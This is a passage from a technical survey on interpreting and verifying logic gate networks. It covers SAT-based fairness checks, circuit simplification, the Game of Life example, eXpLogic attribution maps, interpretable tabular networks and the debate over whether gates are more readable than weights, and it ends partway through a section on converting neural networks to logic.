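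The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each person. It requires that both inputs be valid descriptions of people, that they differ only in the sensitive attribute, that the first copy's confidence be above κ, and that the two copies output different classes. To compare votes, the encoding sorts each class's output bits with the 1s first, so the k-th bit is 1 exactly when the class has at least k votes. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such pair of people exists anywhere in the input space. The team repeated the search with different values of κ to find the lowest one for which the formula is unsatisfiable.

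They trained networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five sets of tabular data, with five random starts for each size and a limit of eight hours:

| Data | Records | Features | Classes | Largest layers at which every fairness check finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 16 | 2 | 100 gates |
| Adult (census income) | 46,033 | 7 | 2 | 300 gates |
| Law School | 21,982 | 9 | 2 | 300 gates |
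| COMPAS (criminal records) | 60,798 | 8 | 3 | 300 gates |
| Adult, five income brackets | 195,665 | 7 | 5 | 300 gates |

The solver finished for only one German Credit model with more than 100 gates per layer. That model had 150 gates per layer, and the solver finished only for gender. Kresse's team think that the size of the encoded input affects solving time, and German Credit has by far the most features. But every fairness query on one of the largest COMPAS models took less than ten seconds, though times rose near the lowest workable κ, much as Cheng's times rose near the point where the answer changed from yes to no.

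When the team varied the output layer and earlier layers separately on the Adult data, adding output gates made solving much slower, but adding earlier gates had little effect. The difficulty seems to lie mainly in comparing votes, which is a bad sign for image circuits because they often have hundreds or thousands of output bits per class. The largest network tested had 900 gates, and the team leave complex image tasks to future work. They also didn't directly compare speed with ordinary networks, because they couldn't reproduce the times reported for the closest earlier method.

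Kresse and colleagues ran the same search for robustness, allowing small changes in every numerical feature. For the larger changes on the two-class Adult data, no input reached the confidence level that the search returned, so the property was true only because it never applied. They discovered this by using the solver to look for an input that reaches that level, a check analysts should make before relying on a proof.

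### What an analyst learns from a proof

Most of these proofs concern the network's input-output behavior, not how the network computes it. They would give the same result for the five-gate full adder and the nine-NAND version, so an analyst can't use them to determine which of the two is on a chip.

A solver can also answer questions about internal wires. Kim and Luedtke's method works through the network layer by layer and proves that certain neurons keep the same value for all images near a given one, or that two neurons can't both be on. An analyst could use such facts to set parts of the network aside, as with the filter in Shi and colleagues' network that turned out to have no effect. But the analyst would still have to name the remaining parts and think of each question for the solver to answer.

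In chip analysis, a proof can establish what a circuit computes. *ReVEAL* (2025) describes a tool that guesses the internal design of an unknown multiplier, picks a matching multiplier from a library and uses a SAT solver to prove that the two are equivalent. The proof shows that the unknown circuit multiplies, because the library circuit is already known to do so. People train networks to classify digits because nobody can write a formula for "looks like a 7", so no library has a reference circuit for a digit classifier. Questions about image networks therefore tend to concern small changes to particular pictures.

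Tabular data are easier in this respect, because attributes such as ethnicity have their own input bits. A solver can prove a statement that a regulator can understand, such as "Changing only the ethnicity never changes a confident decision." But the proof holds every other feature fixed, so a network that passes may still treat ethnic groups differently by relying on a feature correlated with ethnicity.

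## How far logic simplification shrinks a learned circuit

Logic simplification rewrites a circuit with fewer gates while keeping its function. It can therefore give an analyst a shorter description of a network, which a proof about the network does not. Chip designers rely on it to make chips smaller. It often removes at least half the gates from a trained network's circuit, but the result is still far too large for anyone to read.

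### Seven gates reduced to one

Here is a small circuit that training might produce. The inputs `p` and `q` are thermometer bits from one pixel. The bit `p` is 1 if the pixel's brightness is at least 0.25, and `q` is 1 if it is at least 0.5. The input `r` comes from another pixel.

```
one = ALWAYS 1
b   = AND(p, r)
c   = AND(r, p)
d   = COPY(q)
e   = AND(b, one)
f   = OR(d, c)
out = XOR(e, f)
```

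**Constants and pass-through gates.** An AND with a constant 1 returns its other input, so `e` is a copy of `b`, and `d` is a copy of `q`. The tool replaces `e` with `b` and `d` with `q`, which leaves five gates.

**Gates that reach no output.** Nothing uses `one` any more. The tool traces back from the output and deletes every gate it doesn't reach, which leaves four gates.

**Duplicates.** The gates `b` and `c` are the same. The usual way to find such pairs is structural hashing, which files each gate under its function and a sorted list of its inputs, so AND(p, r) and AND(r, p) end up in the same place. *RENESIS* (2026), a chip-design tool, includes this step, and its own six-gate example, with one duplicated AND and one double negation, shrinks to three gates. Here too, three remain:

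```
b   = AND(p, r)
f   = OR(q, b)
out = XOR(b, f)
```

A tool can also rewrite small groups of gates. If `b` is 1, then `f` is 1 and the output is 0. If `b` is 0, then `f` equals `q`, and so does the output. The last two gates therefore compute "q AND NOT b", so a single gate can replace them.

**Input patterns that never occur.** A pixel that reaches 0.5 has also reached 0.25, so `q` is never 1 when `p` is 0. Engineers call such patterns don't-cares, because the circuit may output anything for them. Whenever `q` is 1, `p` is 1 too, and `b` equals `r`. The whole circuit becomes

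```
out = q AND NOT r
```

This differs from the original only for p = 0, q = 1 and r = 1, which no image can produce.

### Impossible inputs and merely unusual ones

Thermometer codes create many don't-cares. With three thresholds, only four of the eight bit patterns can occur, and with 31 thresholds, only 32 of about two billion can. Other don't-cares arise inside a circuit. For example, the full adder's `both` and `passed` are never 1 together. A tool can work out the internal don't-cares from the netlist, but someone has to specify the input code.

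Real photographs are a tiny fraction even of the patterns that the code allows. Nobody has a formula for that subset, so a tool can only estimate it from examples. *Scalable Interconnect Learning in Boolean Networks* (Kresse, Yu and Lampert, 2025) tests two ways of doing this. The first records each gate's output on all the training images and replaces the gate with a constant if it gives the same value in, say, 95% of cases. The second keeps one gate from each pair whose outputs are strongly correlated. This second method preserved accuracy better. It cut a network of 9,000 gates to about 4,500, with the same accuracy as a network trained at the smaller size from the start.

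Neither method preserves the function. A gate that is 0 on 95% of the images may matter on the other 5%, and a proof about the pruned circuit need not hold for the original.

### The Game of Life as a test case

The smallest possible size of a learned circuit is usually unknown, because nobody knows a better way to compute its function. Conway's Game of Life is an exception. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. A cell is alive at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, or if exactly two are and the cell is already alive.

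*Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues, 2025) trained a logic gate network on this rule. Sixteen small gate trees compare a cell with its neighbors, and a 23-layer network turns their outputs into the cell's next state. The next state depends on nine bits, so the training set could include all 2⁹ = 512 cases. The hardened circuit gets every case right, so it computes the rule exactly. On a larger grid it produces the familiar gliders, blocks and boats.

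Of 3,199 gates, 336 are "active", meaning that they do more than pass an input along. (The layer sizes in the paper add up to only 2,415 gates, a difference it does not explain.)

An engineer would count the live neighbors and check the total:

```
s1, c1   = full adder(n1, n2, n3)    5 gates
s2, c2   = full adder(n4, n5, n6)    5
s3, c3   = half adder(n7, n8)        2
ones, c4 = full adder(s1, s2, s3)    5
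t, d1    = full adder(c1, c2, c3)    5
twos, d2 = half adder(t, c4)         2
four_up  = OR(d1, d2)                1
two_or_3 = twos AND NOT four_up      1
enough   = OR(ones, alive)           1
next     = AND(two_or_3, enough)     1
```

The wires `ones` and `twos` are the two lowest bits of the count, and `four_up` is 1 if the count is four or more. Two and three are the only counts with `twos` = 1 and `four_up` = 0. The cell lives if the count is three, which sets `ones` to 1, or if the count is two and the cell is already alive. The total is 28 gates, so the learned circuit has twelve times as many.

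That ratio probably overstates how many gates the learned circuit needs. Miotti and colleagues excluded only pass-through gates from their count, so the 336 gates may include duplicates and gates with no path to the output. They don't report how many gates would remain after full simplification.

### Rebuilding the circuit from its truth table

If a learned circuit has only nine inputs, an analyst can run it on all 512 input combinations to get its truth table. A tool can then build a new circuit from the table without using the learned gates.

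The output is 1 in 140 rows. Writing these as an OR of AND terms and merging wherever possible leaves 84 terms, one for each of the 56 ways to have three live neighbors and one for each of the 28 ways to have two. A decision diagram is much more compact. It tests the neighbors one at a time and needs to remember only how many have been alive so far, stopping as soon as there are four:

| Bit tested | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 | n5 | n6 | n7 | n8 | The cell |
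|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision points | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Each of these 26 decision points is a choice, "if x then A, else B", which takes at most three gates. Many need only one gate or none because a branch ends in a fixed answer, and the total is 59 gates. A program can do all of this from the table without using the fact that the rule involves counting.

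The method fails for larger networks because every extra input doubles the table. A digit image with 784 one-bit pixels would need about 10²³⁶ rows. Even a single output bit of a six-layer network can depend on 64 inputs, which would need about 18 billion billion rows. A decision diagram can sometimes avoid listing every row, as it did for the 256-pixel digit networks in the previous section, but the diagram may also grow too large.

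Design tools therefore apply the idea to small pieces of the circuit. A gate in the third layer depends on at most eight inputs, so its truth table has at most 256 rows, and the tool can look for a smaller circuit with the same table. *Inverter Redistribution through Self-Dual and Self-Anti-Dual Function Transformation* (2026) describes how modern tools such as ABC chain several operations of this sort, such as rewriting and resubstitution. Each operation changes only a small part of the circuit. If several hundred gates count neighbors in a roundabout way, a series of these small improvements may never turn them into an adder.

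### Checkerboards, stripes and a lizard

Miotti's team also trained circuits to draw pictures. Every cell runs the same circuit over and over, and training compares only the final grid with the target:

| Target | Grid | Bits per cell | Steps | Active gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 16 × 16 | 8 | 20 | 22 |
| Colored stripes | 14 × 14 | 64 | 30 | 465 |
| Lizard outline | 20 × 20 | 128 | 12 | 577 |

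The checkerboard circuit shrank from 22 gates to five when the gates not connected to the output were deleted. Starting from random bits, these five gates build the pattern from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favors a direction. They also work on a grid scaled up by a factor of four, given four times as many steps. If a block of cells is switched off and later switched on again, the pattern repairs itself. The circuit still works when only a random 60% of the cells update at each step, and a circuit trained this way recovered better from damage.

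The lizard grows from a single seed cell and keeps its shape on a 40 × 40 grid. The striped grid starts with every bit at 0, so its cells differ only in their distance from the edges.

Miotti and colleagues suggest that a circuit's size adapts to the complexity of its target, but the evidence is thin. The Game of Life circuit has fifteen times as many active gates as the checkerboard circuit, although its rule needs only 28 gates. The counts for the stripes and the lizard were taken before the step that removed more than three-quarters of the checkerboard's gates, and those two networks also started with more gates than the checkerboard network.

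### Gate counts for image classifiers

For image classifiers, several papers give the number of gates before and after simplification:

| Network | Data | Gates in training | Gates left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wiring, small | CIFAR-10 | 48,000 | 27,000 | 56% |
| Random wiring, large | CIFAR-10 | 1.28 million | 780,000 | 61% |
| Learned wiring, large | CIFAR-10 | 1.28 million | 705,000 | 55% |
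| Gate trees, medium | CIFAR-10 | 7.00 million | 3.66 million | 52% |
| Single-gate filters, large | CIFAR-10 | 2.33 million | 1.09 million | 47% |
| Gate trees, large | MNIST | 3,216,128 | 697,758 | 22% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are from Wang and colleagues, who applied the same simple pruning to every design. The pruning deletes gates that don't contribute to the output and bypasses copies and NOT gates. Removing a NOT requires no extra gate, because the next gate can be replaced with one that inverts that input. For example, "AND with the first input inverted" is one of the sixteen gates.

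The MNIST network is from Petersen and colleagues, whose own synthesis tool makes further simplifications. Many of the copy gates that their networks start with never change, especially in deep networks. The class vote then adds back some 573,000 gates, because the network has about 82,000 output bits and the team estimates that counting them takes seven gates per bit. With the 697,758 logic gates, that makes the 1.27 million gates the paper reports.

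Exact duplicates seem to be rare. Kresse and colleagues searched for them in CIFAR-10 networks with three layers of 12,000 gates. They first simplified each gate's formula and sorted the gates into groups that might match, and then used a SAT solver to compare the gates within each group. The results depended on how many layers had learned their wiring:

| Layers with learned wiring | After deleting unread gates | After merging duplicates |
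|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,058 | 31,897 |
| 2 | 33,575 | 31,774 |
| 3 | 35,514 | 31,436 |

With one learned layer, merging removed only 161 gates. Learning more of the wiring left fewer gates unread but produced more duplicates, and the final sizes were nearly the same. The search compared only gates in the same layer, so a more thorough tool might find more to remove. Each row is a single training run.

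Retraining can shrink a circuit much further than simplification, which reduces the gate count by a factor of about two to five. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, a one-layer MNIST network with learned wiring needs 48 times fewer gates than a randomly wired one of similar accuracy. The smaller network computes a different function that classifies digits about as well. Most of the larger network's extra gates therefore came from the function it had learned, which simplification has to preserve.

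### Counting area during training

In *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, Fieldhouse and Tang (2026) made training account for the area of each gate. They mapped a network gate by gate onto the standard cells of a real manufacturing process and simulated the resulting chip layout. A NAND cell takes up 7.6 square micrometers and an XOR cell 15.2. Because the logic isn't simplified before mapping, a copy gate becomes a buffer as large as a NAND, and even a constant needs a cell of 5.7 square micrometers.

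A unit's expected area during training is the average of the sixteen cell areas, weighted by the gates' probabilities. Fieldhouse and Tang added a small multiple of this area to the error that training minimizes:

| Data | Area without penalty | Area with penalty | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.00 mm² | 1.95 mm² | 98.04% | 97.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.79 mm² | 9.62 mm² | 60.07% | 58.82% |

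With the penalty, the average gate in the MNIST network took up 6.1 square micrometers. Only constants and NOT gates are smaller than 7.6, so they must make up at least 79% of the network. This leaves at most about a fifth of the gates to combine two inputs, yet accuracy fell by less than 0.4 points. An ordinary simplifier could delete or absorb nearly all of the constants and NOT gates.

For the full chip layout, Fieldhouse and Tang switched to 18 layers of 4,000 gates each, because the wires between layers of 64,000 were too hard to fit on the chip. They estimate that the design classifies 41.8 million digits a second.

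### When the smaller circuit hides the trained one

Deleting gates whose outputs are unused, bypassing copies and merging exact duplicates leave every remaining wire with the value it had in the trained network, so these simplifications are harmless to an analyst who wants to know how the network works. In the seven-gate example, `b` means the same before and after these steps.

With rewriting, by contrast, the two-gate version no longer has the wire `f`, and the final version, "q AND NOT r", has also lost `b` and the input `p`. Someone who saw only the final version would conclude that the network ignores the lower brightness threshold, `p`. Its answers on real images don't depend on `p`, but the trained gates do read it.

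The Game of Life is a larger example. The 28-gate counter adds up the neighbors in parallel, the 59-gate circuit keeps a running count, and the 84-term formula lists patterns without counting. Each gives the same output as the learned circuit on every input. An analyst who replaces the learned circuit with the counter therefore gets a correct and readable account of the rule, but the replacement is not evidence that the network itself counts neighbors.

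Simplification can also disrupt the regularity of a convolutional network. At the edges of the image, some copies of a gate tree read padding that is always 0, so a tool could shrink them, but then they would no longer match the other copies. Petersen and colleagues kept the removable gates in their counts and preserved the repetition.

Simplification also blurs the boundaries between modules. *BitLogic* (2026), a framework for training such networks for programmable chips, reports synthesized sizes for a whole design and for its input encoder, logic layers and output stage. The sizes of the parts don't add up to the size of the whole, because the synthesis tool moves logic between them. Chip analysts know this problem from designs like Maggie, and it affects their tools too. *BoolE* (2025), which looks for known functions in optimized circuits, notes that a standard method of finding functional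 blocks works less well once optimization has altered the structure.

An analyst can still relate some of the simplified circuit to the trained one by keeping both and using a SAT solver to find wires that always carry the same value in each. Conclusions about those wires also apply to the trained network, but not conclusions about unmatched wires, which belong only to the simplified circuit.

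## Whether the gates of a learned circuit can be given meanings

Simplifying a circuit makes it shorter, and a proof about it is exact, but neither shows what any particular gate stands for. To give a gate a meaning, an analyst has to name an input property that the gate responds to, such as "the top of the digit is curved", and show that the rest of the circuit uses the gate's output as a signal of that property.

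A few gates have an obvious role. In networks trained with random gate selection, Yousefi and colleagues found "always 1" gates mainly in the last layer. Each adds a constant bias of one vote to its class. Almost every class has several, and removing the same number from each class would not change which one wins. Gates whose output depends on the image are harder to describe.

### Tracing votes back to pixels

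*eXpLogic* (Wormald, Koblah and colleagues, 2025) applies chip analysts' method of fan-in cone tracing to logic gate networks. Its algorithm starts at a class's output and works back toward the pixels. It marks a wire plus if a 1 on it favors the class and minus if a 0 does, flipping the sign at each inverting gate along the path.

Suppose that one of a digit's votes comes from these gates:

```
u    = OR(p1, p2)
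v    = NOR(p3, p4)
vote = AND(u, v)
```

In a certain image, `p1` is 1 and the other three pixels are 0, so the digit gets the vote. To explain this image, the trace keeps only the wires whose values support the digit. It goes through the AND and the OR with a plus sign, keeps `p1` and drops `p2`, which is 0. The NOR inverts, so `p3` and `p4` get minus signs, and the trace keeps both because they are 0. (The printed pseudocode would reject every wire with a minus sign here, but the published maps do contain such pixels, so this is probably a slip in the write-up.)

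The program adds up the signs at each pixel and draws the totals as a map. Light pixels supported the digit by being on, and dark pixels by being off. To draw a general picture of a digit, the program replaces each wire's value for one image with the share of images in which that wire is 1, and averages traces made with different cutoffs.

Wormald's team trained five networks on handwritten digits, cropped to 20 × 20 one-bit pixels. Each network has 5,010 nodes: two layers of 2,500 gates and ten class counters. The team kept the networks small enough to explain, which limited their average accuracy to 91.2%. The team's general maps for 0 and 1 look like average images of those digits. For one correctly classified 2, the team traced the result to 95 supporting pixels. For an 8 misclassified as a 2, the trace showed that the dark center had supported the wrong answer.

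A path of gates connects every pixel on these maps to the digit. But the maps only link pixels and digits, which both had known meanings already, and they don't give meanings to the 5,000 gates in between.

Most of those gates are poor candidates for names like "loop" or "stroke". An output gate in a two-layer network depends on at most four of the 400 pixels, and random wiring scatters them across the image. Only about 2% of all pairs of pixels touch, so about 46 of the 2,500 first-layer gates would read two neighboring pixels. A truth table of at most 16 rows describes any output gate completely, but the description will usually be something like "this pixel is on and that one, on the other side of the image, is off". If the network responds to the loop of a 6 at all, it does so only through the sum of 250 such outputs.

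Adding up the signs also loses information about how pixels combine. Compare two circuits with two votes each:

- AND(a, b) and AND(c, d)
- AND(a, c) and AND(b, d)

When all four pixels are on, both circuits produce the same map, with one plus at every pixel. If `c` and `d` are then switched off, the top circuit still gives one vote but the bottom circuit gives none, a difference that can't be predicted from the map.

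XOR gates cause a different problem because no fixed sign describes how an input affects the output. Switching on one input raises the output if the other input is 0 and lowers it if the other input is 1. For a single image, the algorithm could check the other input to choose the sign, but the published version chooses it by gate type. This could matter a great deal in a network like Petersen's four-layer network for color photographs, where XOR and XNOR were the most common gates in the last layer.

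### Testing the maps

If a map marks the pixels that matter, changing those pixels should soon change the network's answer. Wormald's team altered each image in small steps in the direction given by the map and measured how far they had to go. They compared their maps with random directions and with two standard methods for ordinary networks, both based on the gradient of the class score:

| Direction of change | Average distance | Images whose answer changed |
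|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.9 | 92.1% |
| Gradient | 12.8 | 69.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| eXpLogic map for the image | 5.9 | 91.2% |
| eXpLogic map for the class | 5.5 | 92.0% |

Completely flipping k pixels moves an image a distance of √k, so a distance of 5.9 is equivalent to flipping about 35 pixels, 7.9 to about 62 and 12.8 to about 164.

The eXpLogic maps clearly do better than random directions, which is the comparison that matters most. Beating the gradient methods means little, since those did worse than chance. Gradient methods were designed for smooth functions, and a gate's output changes in jumps. However, a general map for the class did as well as one made for the particular image, which suggests that tracing the individual decision adds little on this test.

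The averages also seem to cover only the images whose answer changed. When the team altered only the pixels that had supported the digit by being on, the average distance for single-image maps fell to 3.7, but just 25.4% of the answers changed. The lower average may come from the images whose answers were easiest to change.

Even 35 pixels may be far more than necessary. The two-digit networks that Shi's team compiled into decision diagrams changed their answers on real images after an average of 2.61 or 4.47 pixel flips, although those networks were quite different. A solver can search for the smallest change instead of following the one plausible direction that a map gives.

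### Cutting out the part for one digit

Wormald's team also used fan-in tracing to extract a subnetwork for each digit, keeping only the gates upstream of that digit's counter. The subnetworks were 86% smaller than the full network on average and about 10% faster. (The abstract gives 87% and 8%.)

The reduction in size comes almost entirely from the network's layout rather than from what it learned. Each digit has 250 output gates, which can read at most 500 gates in the first layer. With the counter, each digit's subnetwork has at most 751 of the 5,010 nodes, or 15%, so an untrained network with the same layout would also shrink by at least 85%. Deeper networks would shrink less, because each digit depends on more gates with every layer back from the output. In Petersen's six-layer digit network, with 64,000 gates per layer, random wiring would leave roughly 40 to 50% of the gates in each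 digit's subnetwork.

Each subnetwork tests for a single digit, such as 3, by comparing its count with a threshold. The subnetworks' average accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 98% for the full network. Always answering "no" would score about 90%, since about a tenth of the images show any given digit. The subnetwork for 8 scored 90.4%, and barely half of the images it accepted were 8s.

The published table also contains an error. It gives a recall of about 11% for every digit, which would mean that the subnetworks miss most of the images they should accept. For the digit 0, the precision (the share of accepted images that are correct) is 79.2% and the recall is 11.1%. The F1 score, which combines the two, should then be

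2 × 0.792 × 0.111 / (0.792 + 0.111) ≈ 0.19

but the table has 0.87. A recall of about 96% would fit both that score and the listed accuracy of 97.2%, so the recall column is almost certainly wrong and the subnetworks are better than it suggests.

The drop from 98% to 94.8% comes entirely from no longer comparing a digit's count with the other nine, because every gate that affects that count is still in its subnetwork. A count of 140 for "3" might be strong evidence in one image and weak evidence in another. So even the class counters, the best-labelled wires in the circuit, have a clear meaning only in relation to each other.

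### Small networks with named inputs

The most readable learned circuits work on tables of data. Yue and Jha (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks*, train the gates, the wiring and the cutoffs that turn features into bits. If training pushes a cutoff outside a feature's range, the bit is constant. SymPy, an algebra program, then simplifies the circuit, which often removes whole features. One of their networks for liver disease uses five of the ten features and has an accuracy of 72.5%, averaged over the classes. Another, for heart failure, uses six of eleven and reaches 70.5%.

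Suh and Jha go through a decision by a network of this kind, trained to detect hepatitis C. It needs only four of twelve features and has an accuracy of 93.63%. For one patient with the disease, it counted eight votes for "disease" and seven for "healthy". Tracing the "disease" votes back led to five conditions on three enzymes in the blood:

- alkaline phosphatase above 40.16
- alkaline phosphatase above 40.62
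- aspartate aminotransferase at most 55.70
- aspartate aminotransferase at most 55.09
- gamma-glutamyl transferase at most 36.22

A doctor could follow this without knowing anything about neural networks. But this explanation leaves out the seven votes for "healthy", in a case decided by a single vote. Four of the five conditions also form two pairs of near-duplicates, so the list contains less evidence than it seems to.

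The direction of some conditions is also odd. High levels of the last two enzymes are common signs of liver damage, but here low levels count toward disease. There may be a good reason for this, or it may be a quirk of a small set of patients. A doctor could notice the problem by reading the rules, but couldn't tell from them which explanation is right.

The approach also works for predicting numbers. In *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Tabular Regression* (2025), Yue and Jha give each rule a coefficient and add up the coefficients of the rules that are true. These continuous coefficients don't make the rules harder to read.

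Time series, such as sensor recordings, are harder because a single reading means little. Yue and Jha (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification*, therefore first convert each series into a few dozen statistics with known definitions. On one dataset, a network using eight of 25 such statistics reached 99.8% accuracy.

Using named statistics has drawbacks. Over 51 datasets, the best of ten logic networks averaged 81.1% accuracy when it could choose from 40 statistics, while MultiRocket, a leading method for time series, averaged 85.1%. Methods of MultiRocket's type use about 10,000 to 50,000 features produced by convolution filters, which don't come with names. Yue and Jha also note that their statistics can lose the order of events, which no rule applied afterwards can recover.

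Much of these networks' readability comes from people choosing inputs that already mean something. Training helps by selecting which inputs each gate combines, and simplification leaves few enough rules to fit on a page. If alkaline phosphatase were called x7, the rule "x7 > 40.62" would be just as exact, but a doctor couldn't interpret it. Pixels can be named by their positions, but people don't think about handwriting one pixel at a time.

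### Chip analysts' methods on a circuit nobody designed

Without meaningful inputs, an analyst might hope to find meaningful groups of gates, as chip analysts do. Their methods rely on habits of human designers:

| Method | What it relies on | What a randomly wired learned circuit offers |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing the netlist into modules | Gates in a module connect mostly to each other | Connections chosen by chance |
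| Grouping bits into numbers | Bits of one number go through similar logic | Cones of nearly the same shape everywhere |
| Finding registers and control logic | Memory elements | Usually no memory |
| Matching groups to a library | Designers reuse standard modules | Standard modules only in the class vote |
| Recovering formulas | Known number boundaries and familiar kinds of expression | Familiar arithmetic only in the class vote |

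Karadağ and colleagues note that most methods for identifying what a group of gates computes use similarities between modules. *CRESS* describes matching the groups to a library, which for a digit classifier would need entries like "detects a closed loop". Tang and colleagues explain that methods for recovering arithmetic depend on the forms of expression that the circuit's structure suggests. Much other work, including *LADA* (2026), is about registers, which most learned circuits don't have.

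A clustering program would still divide a randomly wired circuit into groups, but the groups would mostly reflect the random wiring. This result is worse than finding no groups, because an analyst might try to interpret it.

Simplification, fan-in tracing and equivalence checking still work, because they depend only on what the gates compute. In convolutional networks like those of Park and colleagues, a tool that searches for similar structures should also find the repeated gate trees easily.

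The trees in the first layer may be the best place to look for meaningful parts. A tree with eight inputs has only 256 input patterns, and if its inputs are single pixels from one small window, an analyst could draw every pattern that makes it output 1. If all of those patterns contained a horizontal edge, "horizontal edge" would be a well-supported name for the tree. This is harder in later layers, where the inputs are the outputs of other trees. A property may also be encoded across several wires, so that no single wire represents it.

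No published study appears to have run a netlist-analysis tool such as HAL on a trained logic gate network, though one may well exist unnoticed because the two fields have little contact. The closest known attempt, eXpLogic, borrows only fan-in tracing from netlist analysis. The table above is therefore a prediction based on how the methods work, not a record of observed failures.

Language models might do better than tools built around standard modules. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) introduces LOCA, a system in which language models rewrite anonymized netlists as readable hardware code. A solver checks that the code is equivalent to the netlist. A gate-by-gate copy would pass this check, so LOCA also requires the code to be compact. Neither requirement involves the designer's original code, so both could be applied to a learned circuit.

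A failure would be harder to interpret, because it could come from the method or from the circuit. Even large models failed on some small controllers when they had to work from the whole netlist at once, and LOCA's results depend on how the netlist is divided. A randomly wired circuit may have no good places to divide it. It may also have no short description, in which case even a perfect analyst would fail.

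### Whether gates are easier to read than weights

The case for optimism starts from small examples. In a 2025 forum post, Caleb Biddulph argued that logic gate networks could be much more interpretable than ordinary ones, using the five-gate checkerboard circuit as an illustration. The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Each gate reads only two wires, so the connections are sparse.
2. Each gate computes an exact function, so a description of all the gates leaves nothing out.
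3. A person with enough time could therefore understand everything the network does.

Biddulph expects a researcher could eventually work out the main points of an ordinary network, but would always wonder whether more was going on in the error terms.

The premise about sparse connections is true of the gates but not of the class vote, which adds up hundreds or thousands of bits. The premise about exactness is true. The problem is with the conclusion. The usual objection is that nobody can read millions of gates or millions of weights, so both kinds of network need higher-level explanations. Petersen's large digit network has 697,758 logic gates after simplification. Reading them at one minute per gate would take almost six years of full-time work and produce only a list of truth tables.

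A higher-level explanation also brings back the error term. If an analyst summarizes 300 gates as "detects a loop at the top", the summary will be wrong for some images, just as a sparse autoencoder's features miss some of a network's activity. The error is easier to deal with in a circuit, because if the analyst can state the summary as a formula, a solver can search for an input where it fails or prove that there is none. But nobody has a formula for "a loop at the top", so this advantage shrinks as the summary gets closer to a human concept.

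Even a circuit small enough to read in full can be hard to interpret. Someone could read every gate of the 8,000-gate digit circuit by Fojcik's team in a few weeks and still be no better able to explain what distinguishes a 7 from other digits. Biddulph accepts that sparse connections are of little use without accurate labels such as "this is a tree detector", and suggests combining gates with something like a sparse autoencoder to find those labels.

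Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that the central problem of interpretability is finding out what each node stands for, and that this problem is the same for a logical model as for a neural network. The example is a well-known causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. The words make the diagram look clear, but the mathematics doesn't use them, so the same diagram could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work. If random strings replaced the words, a reader would have to work out what each node means.

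The argument fits learned circuits well, since training produces gates without labels. It applies less to the hepatitis network, where the input labelled "alkaline phosphatase" receives a laboratory measurement of that enzyme. Later gates can also be given meanings, because a gate that combines two labelled conditions can be defined in terms of both. But the definitions grow with every layer, so this works only for small circuits.

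One reply to Wentworth was that neural networks are hard to read because they are learned. People find logical models readable because they choose the meaning of each part before building it, and a neural network built by hand in the same way would be readable too. Comparing Maggie with a learned circuit supports this, since both are netlists but only Maggie's gates were arranged by engineers who had parts in mind. Another commenter pointed to game engines and rendering software, which are too large for any one person to understand fully but are still far more readable than a trained network because people divided them into parts with known purposes.

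Others objected that Wentworth's title goes too far, because a difference of degree can still be important. A later commenter on the post imagined a problem that takes N unlabelled numbers to solve with deep learning and M with a logical or probabilistic model. The commenter argued that if M is 5 and N is 5,000, the smaller model is obviously easier to interpret, but if M is a trillion and N a quadrillion, neither can be interpreted and calling one more readable would be misleading. Wentworth agreed that the two differ quantitatively but maintained that the main problem is the same for both.

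Yue and Jha's 2024 experiments make it possible to compare M and N directly. This table gives the average accuracy of each type of model and how many numbers it has to store:

| Data | Logic network | Ordinary network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 66.5%, 98 | 69.1%, 318 | 63.9%, 15 |
| Heart failure | 68.4%, 111 | 59.7%, 392 | 65.2%, 14 |
| Hepatitis C | 91.1%, 127 | 91.3%, 900 | 90.7%, 21 |
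| Mushrooms | 100%, 1,300 | 100%, 12,900 | 97.6%, 18 |
| Letters | 69.1%, 1,300 | 94.7%, 7,900 | 39.7%, 101 |

The logic networks need three to ten times fewer numbers than the ordinary ones. On the medical data, this reduction is enough to fit the network's diagram on a page. Decision trees are smaller still. On hepatitis C, the tree uses a sixth as many numbers as the logic network and scores less than half a point lower, so someone who only wants a readable model for a small table of data may not need gates.

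The letters task is the hardest of these, with 26 classes. On this task the logic network is six times smaller than the ordinary network but more than 25 points less accurate, so its M is not the number of parts needed to match the ordinary network's performance.

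## What is lost when a trained continuous network is converted into logic

If a logic gate network trained from scratch does badly, the cause is hard to pin down. Gates may suit the task poorly, or a good circuit may exist that training failed to find. Converting a network that already works is a sharper test, because an analyst can run the network and the circuit on the same inputs and measure the loss. Accuracy is how often the circuit gives the correct answer. Agreement is how often it gives the same answer as the network, right or wrong. (Distillation into a logic network also starts from an existing network, but only uses it as a teacher for a new one.)

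In principle, a network can be converted into logic without losing anything, because a chip that runs it is already a digital circuit whose whole computation could be written as gates. Li and colleagues built one part of such a circuit, a multiplier for two numbers in an eight-bit format. They reduced it to 240 AND terms, and it gives the correct product for all 64,516 pairs of values. Storing the weights of two small language models in this format changed test accuracy by only 0.1 points. A circuit made of these multipliers and matching adders could reproduce the network exactly, but it would be no easier to read than the weights. The losses described below come from trying to make the circuit small.

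### Early conversions of small networks

In *NullaNet*, Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram (2018) trained digit classifiers with binary activations and real-valued weights, then replaced some of the hidden layers with logic. Each neuron had too many possible input patterns to list, so they recorded its output only for the patterns that occurred on the training images and treated all others as don't-cares. Unlike the impossible patterns of a thermometer code, these don't-cares can occur on new images, where the formula's output may differ from the neuron's.

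| Network | Ordinary activations | Binary activations | Hidden layers as logic |
|---|---|---|---|
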